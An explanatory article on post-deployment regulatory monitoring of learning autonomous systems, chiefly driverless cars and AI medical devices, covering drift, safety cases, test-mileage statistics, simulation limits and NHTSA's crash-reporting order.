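# How regulators monitor learning autonomous systems after deployment

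## What does it mean for a regulator to monitor a learning machine?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and judging evidence about how a system behaves after its release. Public authorities have long done this for medicines, aircraft and cars, but machine learning makes it harder. Engineers train a learning system on data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so they know how it behaves only as far as they have tested it. Its behaviour in use can also change after an authority has examined it. A taxi company can send a new version of its driving software to every car overnight. When a hospital buys a new scanner, a diagnostic program that worked well on the old scanner's images may misread the new ones. In both cases, the authority has to find out what the product does now. Most practical experience comes from automated driving and medical devices, because regulators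 have monitored them longest.

### Three kinds of learning system

An autonomous system carries out a task and makes the decisions it requires without a person stepping in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its glossary of digital health terms, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A program that marks a possible abnormality for a radiologist to examine is assistive, while one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist is autonomous. The corresponding term for road vehicles is automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, within stated conditions, without a human driver. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of how to assure and regulate automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use "automation" rather than "autonomy" because "autonomy" can suggest a machine that adapts its own goals. They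 would not use such a machine for safety-related tasks in open environments.

For a regulator, much depends on whether a system's behaviour can change after release, and on who changes it.

Some systems do not change after the maker has trained, tested and released them, so the same input always produces the same output. A camera function that reads speed-limit signs and warns the driver can work this way for the life of the car. A program that analyses skin images for signs of cancer can also work this way.

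Others change in steps, when the maker retrains the model on new data and sends out a new version. Between updates, they behave like fixed systems. Driverless taxis, for example, record their trips, engineers train and test the next version away from the road, and the fleet receives it over the air. Similarly, the maker of software that looks for suspicious lesions in mammograms might retrain it on more scans so that it misses fewer lesions.

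A continually learning system keeps changing while people use it. The FDA's 2019 paper on changes to medical software that uses machine learning, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, splits this process into two stages. The algorithm first "learns" a change, for example from new cases in its training database, and the "update" happens when the changed version goes into use. Both stages can be automated, so a device could tune itself to one hospital's patients or one physician's preferences. Two hospitals that bought the same product might have rather different versions of it a year later.

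Nearly all learning systems in service stay fixed between updates. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that the AI medical devices on the US market were "locked", the FDA's word for an algorithm that does not change with use. A maker may still replace a locked algorithm with a newer one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) also covers devices that automatically install changes to their own models, which leaves continual learning possible. Autonomous driving companies also generally train their models in the training centre rather than letting vehicles learn on the road.

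### Approval before release and oversight after it

Before a product is released, a regulator can examine the evidence and decide whether the product may go on sale. After release, the regulator can collect reports of harm, inspect, investigate and order repairs. Traditional regulation of devices and vehicle parts relies heavily on control before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one moment and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, whereas makers of AI-enabled devices expect to change them. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* acknowledges that the agency's traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies".

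A single approval can work well for a part like a brake pad. An engineer can measure its friction, wear and heat resistance on a test rig. Later pads have the same composition as the one tested, and they fail in a few familiar ways. A garage can check the remaining thickness once a year. By contrast, no test programme can cover every traffic situation that a learned driving system will meet. Next month's version may differ from the one the authority examined, and the streets change even when the software stays the same. Yearly inspections help little. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), periodic technical inspections were never meant for systems this complex.

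A regulator approves a system only for its operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) in which the system is designed and permitted to work. A taxi service, for example, might have permission for city streets at up to 40 miles an hour, except in snow. Good results inside that domain don't show how the cars would perform in snow. If the regulator becomes worried, it can narrow the domain without taking every car off the road.

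Drift is a change in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answers, that can make the system less accurate. The FDA's examples from medicine include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and how clinics collect data. Fixed systems need monitoring too, because drift can make a program less accurate even when nobody has changed its code.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) uses the object-detection component of a self-driving car as its example. The main claim is that the component meets a particular safety requirement. Narrower claims support it: the component passed the relevant tests, the tests were sufficient for the intended operating conditions, the test vehicle adequately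 represented the real one, and a design review found no errors that could contribute to a hazard.

Any of these claims can become untrue after release. Road conditions may differ from those predicted, a change to the vehicle may make it unlike the one tested, and an update may replace the component that passed the tests. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy therefore examine each claim in the argument before release and ask what evidence from operation would defeat it. They then specify what to monitor for that evidence, how to judge the readings and what value should trigger a response. This ties the monitoring to the reasons for the approval, whereas engineers might otherwise measure whatever data happened to be available. However, the method covers only challenges that somebody can foresee, and they illustrate it on a simplified case without trying it on a working fleet.

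### The authorities

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA does not approve models before sale. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test or operate driverless cars in the state, and can suspend them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, and has authorised roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service.

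In June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must maintain an audited safety management system, monitor and report on performance after deployment, and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data. The UN texts call the monitoring duty "in-service monitoring and reporting". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley on the January draft of the rules, notes that the drafters chose the safety case over a single performance threshold.

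One part of this package, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. In the European Union, the Commission writes the detailed rules and national authorities grant the approvals. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. NHTSA is revising voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists safety cases and continuous safety monitoring of fleets among the possible chapters.

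### The monitoring loop

Monitoring has the same five steps whoever does it: observe what the system does, detect that something has changed, diagnose the cause, apply a remedy, and check that it worked. An invented case shows what each step involves.

A company operates driverless taxis in a city. In April a parcel firm there replaces its vans with cargo bicycles, each carrying a tall white box. Engineers trained the taxis' software before any such bicycle appeared in the city. When a cargo bicycle waits at the kerb, the software often classifies it as street furniture, predicts that it will stay still, and steers the taxi too close as the rider pulls out.

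The observations arrive separately, and at this stage nobody has connected them. The cars record some sudden swerves, two cyclists complain, and the company reports to the regulator that a taxi has knocked a rider down.

Detection starts when an analyst counts close passes. The fleet's count rose sixfold, from 6 in March to 36 in May, while the company doubled its service from 60,000 miles a month to 120,000. To get a rate, the analyst divides the count by the exposure, or amount of use, which here is the miles driven. The rate rose from 1 close pass per 10,000 miles to 3, a threefold increase that still deserves attention if chance does not explain it.

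During diagnosis, engineers suspect a software update that the company released in April. They run the recorded scenes through the previous version and get the same wrong label, so the update did not cause the fault. The cause is drift, meaning that the street changed and the software did not adapt. Going back to the older version, the usual quick remedy for a bad update, would not have fixed the problem.

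The company then stops serving the delivery district during working hours, which narrows the operational design domain, and retrains the model with several thousand images of the bicycles. It releases the new version in July.

Close passes of bicycles fall back to about 1 per 10,000 miles. Because retraining can disturb behaviour that was previously sound, the analysts also look for other problems. They find that the taxis now brake sharply beside white parcel lockers, which leaves drivers behind them little time to react. The loop starts again with this new problem.

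### Three monitors

Three different monitors could have caught the fault with the bicycles, and they work at very different distances from it.

Onboard software monitors a single vehicle from second to second. It can check that the sensors work and that the car is still inside its operational design domain, and it can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, when the car cannot safely continue. Burton and McDermid describe the general design as a "managed system" that does the task and a "managing system" that monitors and adapts it when the risk grows. They identify the main difficulty as building a managing system that can recognise hazards the managed system has no representation of. The bicycles are such a hazard. The cameras worked and the software registered an object in the right place, so a monitor that checked for broken sensors or low confidence might well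 have raised no alarm.

The company watches its fleet over days and months. It learns little from a single wrong label, but it can count errors across all its cars. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of missed detections across a fleet in a set period. They also class procedures as monitors, such as reviewing bug reports and vehicle change records. The company usually has the most detailed data and knows the design best, but it has a commercial interest in what the monitoring finds and normally sees only its own vehicles.

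The regulator checks both whether the on-board safeguards work and whether the company's own monitoring would find a problem and deal with it. It receives far less data than the company, but it can compare companies. Burton and McDermid propose that operators and manufacturers track a set of risk indicators and report some of them to the authorities. They build on a proposal from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would separate approval before operation from the work of an "in-use regulator". That regulator would compare the observed accident rate with a target. Burton and McDermid mention one hazardous event in ten million hours, a figure that bodies such as the EU have suggested. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the target, the regulator would work with that manufacturer. If all makes had the same problem, it would suspect the technical rules and revise them.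 So if a second taxi company's cars also passed too close to the cargo bicycles, the regulator might conclude that the required tests lacked such bicycles, which neither company could easily have established alone.

The regulator's monitor is also the least developed of the three. Authorities have collected reports of accidents and device failures for years, but continuous assessment based on operating data is less established. In April 2026 Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, described the in-use safety assessment of automated driving as "conceptual, not yet operational". In medicine even the legal authority is unsettled, and the US Congress has required the FDA to report whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI-enabled devices perform after deployment.

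## Why can testing before release not cover every scenario?

Regulators need to monitor learning systems after release because testing can't cover every situation these systems will meet. There are four reasons for this. Deaths are so rare that test drives can't measure their rate. Dangerous situations may be so varied that most of them never come up in testing. Roads and people change after the tests end. And traffic rules don't say in advance what counts as correct driving in every case. These problems call for different responses. More test miles help to measure a death rate, for instance, but don't settle what a rule means.

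### Too few miles

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its true death rate is about 3/n per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If every mile carries the same risk r, independently of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) for small r. A rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely is hard to reconcile with that record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n. The rule also applies to patients, so a program that finds every tumour in a test set of 300 cancers could still be missing one in a hundred.

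In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles a developer would need. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

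The required mileage has barely changed in a decade. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 272 million miles. The latest rate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for January to June 2026, which gives 294 million. The full-year rate is the fairer comparison with 2016 because the first-half rate can be lower, as it was in 2025, at 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the year. The required mileage grows as human drivers get safer, since it takes more miles to show that a system matches a lower rate.

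Kalra and Paddock worked out two harder tests as well, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

| Miles a fleet must drive | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| without any event, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| to estimate its own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
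| to show a rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even a fleet twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail the test in the top row, which looks the easiest. It would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet only as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance. A single death in those miles would raise the upper bound on the death rate from 1.09 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and the fleet would need a total of about 435 million miles to bring it back down. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for some 30 years, says in the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* that he expects nobody will really know how safe such a fleet is before about a billion miles.

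The bottom row requires so many miles because it involves comparing two small rates that are close together. If a fleet really is 20% safer, 11 billion miles of driving would give an 80% chance of proving it, while 5 billion would give about a 50% chance.

With too few miles, the death rate of driverless cars is unknown, which is not evidence that they are dangerous. The long wait implied by the RAND result applies only if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety, a condition the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini noted in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Less severe harm takes fewer miles to detect. A few million miles can reveal a fleet that injures people much more often than human drivers do.

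A larger fleet of 3,000 cars, driving at RAND's pace, would need only five months to cover 275 million miles. Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, claimed 100 million fully autonomous miles by July 2025. But a company collects miles on that scale by running a service, so the authority has to decide whether to allow the service before it has the evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and requirements that authorities revise as they learn more.

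### The long tail

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the total rate of harm, whatever causes it. To reduce that rate, engineers have to find and fix the causes, so the number of causes matters a great deal. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrated this with two imaginary cases. The version below uses two cities and rounder numbers. In each city, engineers drive 100 million test miles, and a "surprise" is a situation that the software handles unsafely.

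| | City with a few common hazards | City with many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| How often each one occurs | once per million miles | once per 10 billion miles |
| Average distance between surprises | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Surprises during testing | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Kinds that turn up in testing | 100 | about 9,950 |
| Kinds that turn up exactly once | 0 | about 9,900 |
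| Distance between surprises after perfect repairs | no surprises left | about 10,100 miles |

The two cities seem equally dangerous at first, and the test produces the same number of surprises in both. In the city with common hazards, each hazard occurs about 100 times during the test, so the engineers see them all. In the other city, any given hazard has only a 1% chance of occurring during the test. The engineers there correctly fix nearly 10,000 faults, but the cars go only 1% further between surprises. In Koopman's original example, a billion miles of testing increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post introducing a paper on the problem, concludes that repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars acceptably safe.

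Koopman labelled the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)" on his slide, and the question mark is fair. One reason to suspect a long tail of rare situations is that each situation combines many features. Ten features of a street scene with five possible values each already give almost 10 million combinations. Even ordinary things that any decent training set contains can combine in ways that change what a car should do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round.

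One repair may fix several rare problems. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that every rare problem is different, so patching one won't fix the rest, but this seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Retraining on one design of cargo bicycle may well help with other designs, and a car that slows down for any object it can't classify copes with thousands of kinds of object at once. Counting kinds of situation therefore overstates the number of separate faults. The table also assumes that every repair works, which is optimistic. Koopman warns that new training data sometimes fail to fix even a known fault. The example shows that testing and fixing can stall, but determining whether this has happened to a given fleet requires that fleet's data.

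### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good-Turing estimate helps explain why testing before release cannot cover every scenario. It gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. To calculate it, divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

The method works because an observation picked at random from the sample would be new to the rest only if its kind appeared exactly once. The share of observations whose kind appeared once is therefore a good guide to how often the next observation will be new.

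In the city with common hazards, no kind of surprise occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero. In the city with rare hazards, 9,900 of the 10,000 surprises were of kinds that occurred only once, so the estimate is 99%. At one surprise per 10,000 miles, that means one new kind about every 10,100 miles. Both cities have the same number of surprises per mile, but an authority could tell them apart by also asking how many kinds had occurred just once.

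The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides situations into kinds. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended it to situations with fewer than some minimum number of examples. They tried it on motion-sensor recordings from two people, cut into 1,533 five-second windows. Sorting the windows by activity alone gave 14 groups, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division of wearable data, they estimated that about 95% of real use falls in situations with fewer than five examples. They got 95% again from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and took the match as a sign that the problem is general.

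A more mundane explanation is that sorting any small sample into enough categories leaves most of them nearly empty. The calculation also used the observed frequencies as probabilities, so any situation missing from the data was assigned zero probability. The 95% figure reflects how finely the data were sorted more than how any product will perform.

A regulator would face the same difficulty. A taxi fleet has seen thousands of events that fit the description "a cyclist pulls out", but "a cargo bicycle with a tall white box pulls out at dusk" may be new to it. The regulator would have to set the categories before the company counted the events, ideally grouping situations that the software handles alike.

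The estimate can also be too low. *Forking* (2026) tested it on text, using training data to estimate how often a short run of text would be followed by something that had never followed it before. The estimates closely tracked the pattern in fresh text but were about 6 to 14% too low. One reason is that the formula assumes independent observations, and neither words in a text nor miles driven are independent. If a fleet passes the same badly marked roadworks every morning, that hazard is logged repeatedly, fewer kinds of hazard appear exactly once, and the estimate falls even though the streets are no more familiar.

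The basic formula has two further weaknesses that matter for safety. It gives a drifting plastic bag the same weight as a child running into the road, although Pal and colleagues define a version weighted by risk. The formula also counts only surprises that somebody noticed, so it may miss a case where a car mistakes a cyclist for street furniture with high confidence and records no surprise.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

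ISO 21448, a car industry standard, deals with "the safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car may misjudge a scene even though its camera works and its software runs as written. Kodiak, a driverless truck company, explains that the standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

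Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas, the known and the unknown. When they know that low sun blinds a camera, they can add a second type of sensor or keep the car off the road at that hour. They look for unknown hazards through driving, simulation and accident analysis, and each hazard they find becomes a known one they can deal with. Finally, they have to argue that the remaining danger is small enough.

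The standard requires different evidence for known and unknown hazards. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the probability of known hazardous scenarios must meet the validation targets, which requires finding out how often each scenario occurs. For unknown hazards, the evaluation must show that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence".

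That second demand is hard to meet because it requires measuring things nobody has described. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting the numerical criterion. They also expect some unknown hazards to remain in any complex system, especially those that arise when several conditions interact, which are harder to predict than glare on a camera. They conclude that a vehicle should be able to absorb unforeseen events as well as withstand the listed ones. Good-Turing can roughly estimate the size of the unknown area, but in the city with a million rare hazards, 100 million miles of testing would shrink that area by only 1%.

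### A changing world

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate are valid only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists software updates and continual changes in the surroundings among the reasons a fleet's past miles may no longer count as evidence of its safety.

If a company updated the software every week on the 3,000 cars that would cover 275 million miles in five months, each version would drive only 12.6 million miles before the next one replaced it. Even if nobody died in that week, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 24 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 20 times the current US rate. To claim anything better, the company would have to argue that the new version is enough like the old one for the earlier miles to count. That argument is often reasonable, since most updates leave most of the software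 alone, but it depends on engineering judgement about the change, however many miles the old version has driven.

Drift of the kind that the cargo bicycles caused could begin the day after an approval, however careful the original tests were.

People may also change their behavior because of the machine. If pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always stop, some may step out in front of them more boldly, and drivers may cut in where they would have waited for a human. A radiologist who has come to trust a program may spend less time on the images it passes as normal. These habits form only after release, so earlier tests can't measure them. A trial with a few cars can only show how people behave around something new to them, because nobody has years of experience with the product yet.

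The number of vehicles also matters. A single stalled test car holds up the drivers behind it, but Yoshida reports that hundreds of Waymo taxis disrupted traffic across San Francisco when they stopped during a power cut in December 2025.

Old test results can still be useful after the world changes. Braking distances measured last year, for example, are probably still right. But regulators can't tell from a test result how long it will stay valid, and detecting when a running fleet has changed for the worse takes separate statistical methods.

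### Rules that leave cases open

Even in a city that never changed, a tester would have to decide which behaviour passes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules can't settle every case. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. A word like "vehicle" has clear cases and borderline cases that its meaning doesn't settle. Hart called this the open texture of rules.

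His two reasons were that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that they therefore haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, and never weighed it against a child's pleasure in a toy car.

Many driving rules call for judgement, such as keeping a safe distance, giving way and taking due care. Suppose a lorry is unloading in a narrow street with a solid centre line. Many human drivers would check the road ahead and cross the line. A developer can simulate this scene a million times and record exactly what the car did each time, but it can't grade any run as a pass or a fail until someone decides what the car should have done.

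Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. In their account, the gap widens when a decision passes from a person who understands the context to a system that doesn't. Until now, human drivers have closed this gap. Koopman (2024) lists "do the right thing" interpretation of rules among the tasks that are left without a human driver to perform them. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry safety standards still include assumptions from human-supervised driving.

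Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and is several years older than the 2026 package, an active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", a phrase that is also open to interpretation. To win approval, a maker does not have to guarantee against collisions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or that nobody could have avoided. A limit of this kind is unavoidable because a maker can't promise safety in the many situations it has never come across. Civil courts may still apply their own tests when they decide who pays for an injury.

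The drafters could define "preventable" precisely for some situations. For cases where another car cuts in, guidance attached to the regulation models how quickly a competent driver reacts and how hard that driver brakes. A collision counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it. "Foreseeable" is harder to define because it depends heavily on how the event is described. Hardly anyone could have foreseen white boxes on cargo bicycles in one district in April, though anyone could have expected new types of vehicle to appear on the streets. After a crash, the maker has good reason to prefer the detailed description, while the injured cyclist has good reason to prefer the general one.

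The limit on what a maker is expected to foresee also changes over time. Once a maker has learned of one collision with such a bicycle, it can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. Incident reports shared between companies therefore add to the scenarios each company must prepare for.

Open texture affects only borderline cases, though. A car that runs over a cyclist waiting at a red light has failed under any reading of the rules, and many useful tests cover cases this clear.

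### What simulation adds

Developers can fairly answer much of this by saying that they don't depend on road miles. They can run billions of miles in a simulator and test every new version of the software on rare cases stored in a scenario library.

Simulation could help in the city with a million rare hazards. Suppose engineers drive 10 billion miles, 100 times the length of the road test, in a simulator that contains every hazard at its true frequency. About 63% of the hazards would appear. Once those were repaired, the cars would meet an unrepaired hazard about every 27,000 miles instead of every 10,000. After 30 billion miles, about 95% of the hazards would have appeared. Simulation would therefore largely solve the problem if a shortage of miles were the only obstacle.

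A simulator may not contain every hazard. One method in ISO 21448 is to vary the features of a scenario systematically or at random, and a random search can put low sun, a wet road and a person carrying a large mirror into the same scene, even if no engineer ever pictured them together. Koopman's statement in his 2018 slides that simulation "Only tests things you have thought of!" is therefore too strong if taken literally. But somebody still has to put a mirror in the simulator, and a simulator built in March, before cargo bicycles with tall white boxes appeared on the roads, would not have included them. The simulated images also need to be realistic, because a mirror that lacks the glare of a real one may not produce the error that the real one would.

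A simulator also can't show how often a scenario occurs in real driving. Suppose a car crashes in one out of every 1,000 simulated runs of some scenario. If the scenario comes up once in 10,000 miles of real driving, the car will crash in it about once every 10 million miles. If it comes up once in a million miles, the car will crash about once every billion miles, a rate 100 times lower. Only observation of real traffic can show which rate is right. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) addresses this by comparing the mix of conditions in a set of test scenarios with the mix in the place where the car will drive. The true mix is unknown, so the method has to estimate it.

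Simulation is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. One realistic simulated crash is enough to reveal a fault, and rerunning a library of scenarios can show whether an update has brought back an old one. But a million clean runs provide little evidence about a situation that the simulator doesn't contain.

### Why undecidability does not settle the matter

Some writers say that complete testing is mathematically impossible. *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) calls full testing and certification before release "theoretically an undecidable problem". Such claims build on Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Later work extended this result to almost any question about what a program does.

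The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers regularly prove particular properties of particular programs by keeping the programs simple. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a car's computer, because its memory is finite and someone could in principle check all its states. In practice there are too many to check. The number of possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits.

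Koopman's slides describe a design that uses this freedom. A complex learned component, the "doer", proposes what the car should do. A much simpler "checker", written as conventional software, blocks any proposal outside a region that engineers have specified as safe. If the checker caps the speed at 40 miles an hour, engineers can prove that the car will never receive a command to go faster, without having to understand the doer. To keep the checker simple, they specify a region smaller than the one that is actually safe, so the car sometimes slows down or stops unnecessarily. Abbass and colleagues similarly write that restricting what a system may learn makes it more predictable but may make it much less useful.

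Such a proof covers only what the checker can measure. Speed is easy to measure, but a rule to stay five feet away from cyclists depends on learned perception to recognise them. Koopman's diagram of how to validate each part of an autonomous vehicle has a row of question marks for machine learning.

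## What do incident reports tell a regulator, and what do they miss?

Regulators usually learn about faults that testing missed through incident reports, which notify the authority that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened. A report can describe a failure that nobody thought to test for. But the regulator receives one only if somebody notices the event, the event fits the definition, and the company sends the report. Unreported events differ from reported ones, so the reports can be misleading.

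### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The current rules, in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They cover automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time but needs a driver to watch the road throughout.

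The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They include carmakers, makers of software and parts, and operators of driverless fleets. Owners and drivers do not have to report. One company on the list, comma.ai, sells a driver-assistance device that people fit to cars they already own. NHTSA began investigating it in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

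When a named company learns of an accident, it first has to decide whether the accident was a "crash" on a public road. The definition includes any impact with a road user or property that allegedly caused damage, injury or death, even if the company's own car didn't touch anything. For example, it covers a collision between two other cars that the company's car allegedly caused by braking suddenly in front of them.

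The company then checks whether the system was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts too. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to shorten the window to five seconds, as in a UN regulation on driver assistance. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in 30 seconds and 440 feet in five. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NHTSA, 2026) keeps the 30 seconds because handing over control takes time and drivers may be confused about who is driving. The longer window also brings in some crashes that the driver alone caused, but investigators can set those reports aside.

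Finally, the outcome determines whether the company must report, and how soon:

| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days (1 day before June 2025) | 5 days (1 day before June 2025) |
| Air bag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | no report (5 days before June 2025) |
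| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | by the 15th of the next month | no report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | by the 15th of the next month, if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | no report |

The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company disputes it or has not verified it. Early reports are therefore often incomplete. If the company later learns something important, such as an injured person's death, it has to send an update the following month.

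### The 2025 cuts and the 2026 renewal

The longer deadline probably made little difference to NHTSA. Companies had complained that a one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends, and NHTSA admitted that its own follow-up often began several days later anyway. The agency also stopped requiring companies to file monthly reports when they had nothing to report, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

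Dropping the requirement to report tow-aways for driver assistance was a more serious loss. If a car under Level 2 control hits a barrier and needs towing, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, NHTSA no longer receives a report. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change in particular and argued that the department should have strengthened the programme instead. The change also means that Level 2 report counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, since a fall could simply be due to companies no longer reporting tow-aways.

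A US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it can collect information in this way. NHTSA's last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, so in 2026 the agency asked for three more. Most of the fourteen comments it received supported the extension. The carmakers' alliance opposed renewing the order in its current form and wanted Level 2 reporting to end. It also argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work, because companies must check every crash they learn of to find the reportable ones. From 2018 to 2022, its members submitted about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under other rules. NHTSA estimated the total work at 19,208 hours a year. Spending an hour on each of those 18,000 claims and notices would roughly double that estimate. The total would still be modest for more than a hundred companies, although the number of cars with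 Level 2 systems is growing.

On 26 May 2026 NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and send its request to the budget office. The order runs until April 2028, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. Companies were still filing reports under it in October 2026.

### What a report can show

One of those October reports came from Waymo. According to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a driverless taxi in Atlanta had stopped for a pickup truck coming the wrong way down a one-way street. As the truck turned, its trailer hit the side of the stationary taxi, and the taxi's passenger went to hospital with alleged minor injuries. A table of crashes would list this as one driverless crash with an injury. The written account suggests the taxi did little wrong, though an investigator might still ask whether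 it could have stopped somewhere better.

Descriptions of several crashes can together reveal a possible defect, even if the regulator does not know the crash rate. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a developer of driverless cars, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped or slow ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride replied that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage, which may be true but does not explain why the cars kept pulling into other vehicles' paths. In August the company recalled 223 vehicles to correct how the software changed lanes and merged. NHTSA also uses complaints and press reports, so some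 of the 16 cases may not have come from its crash-reporting order.

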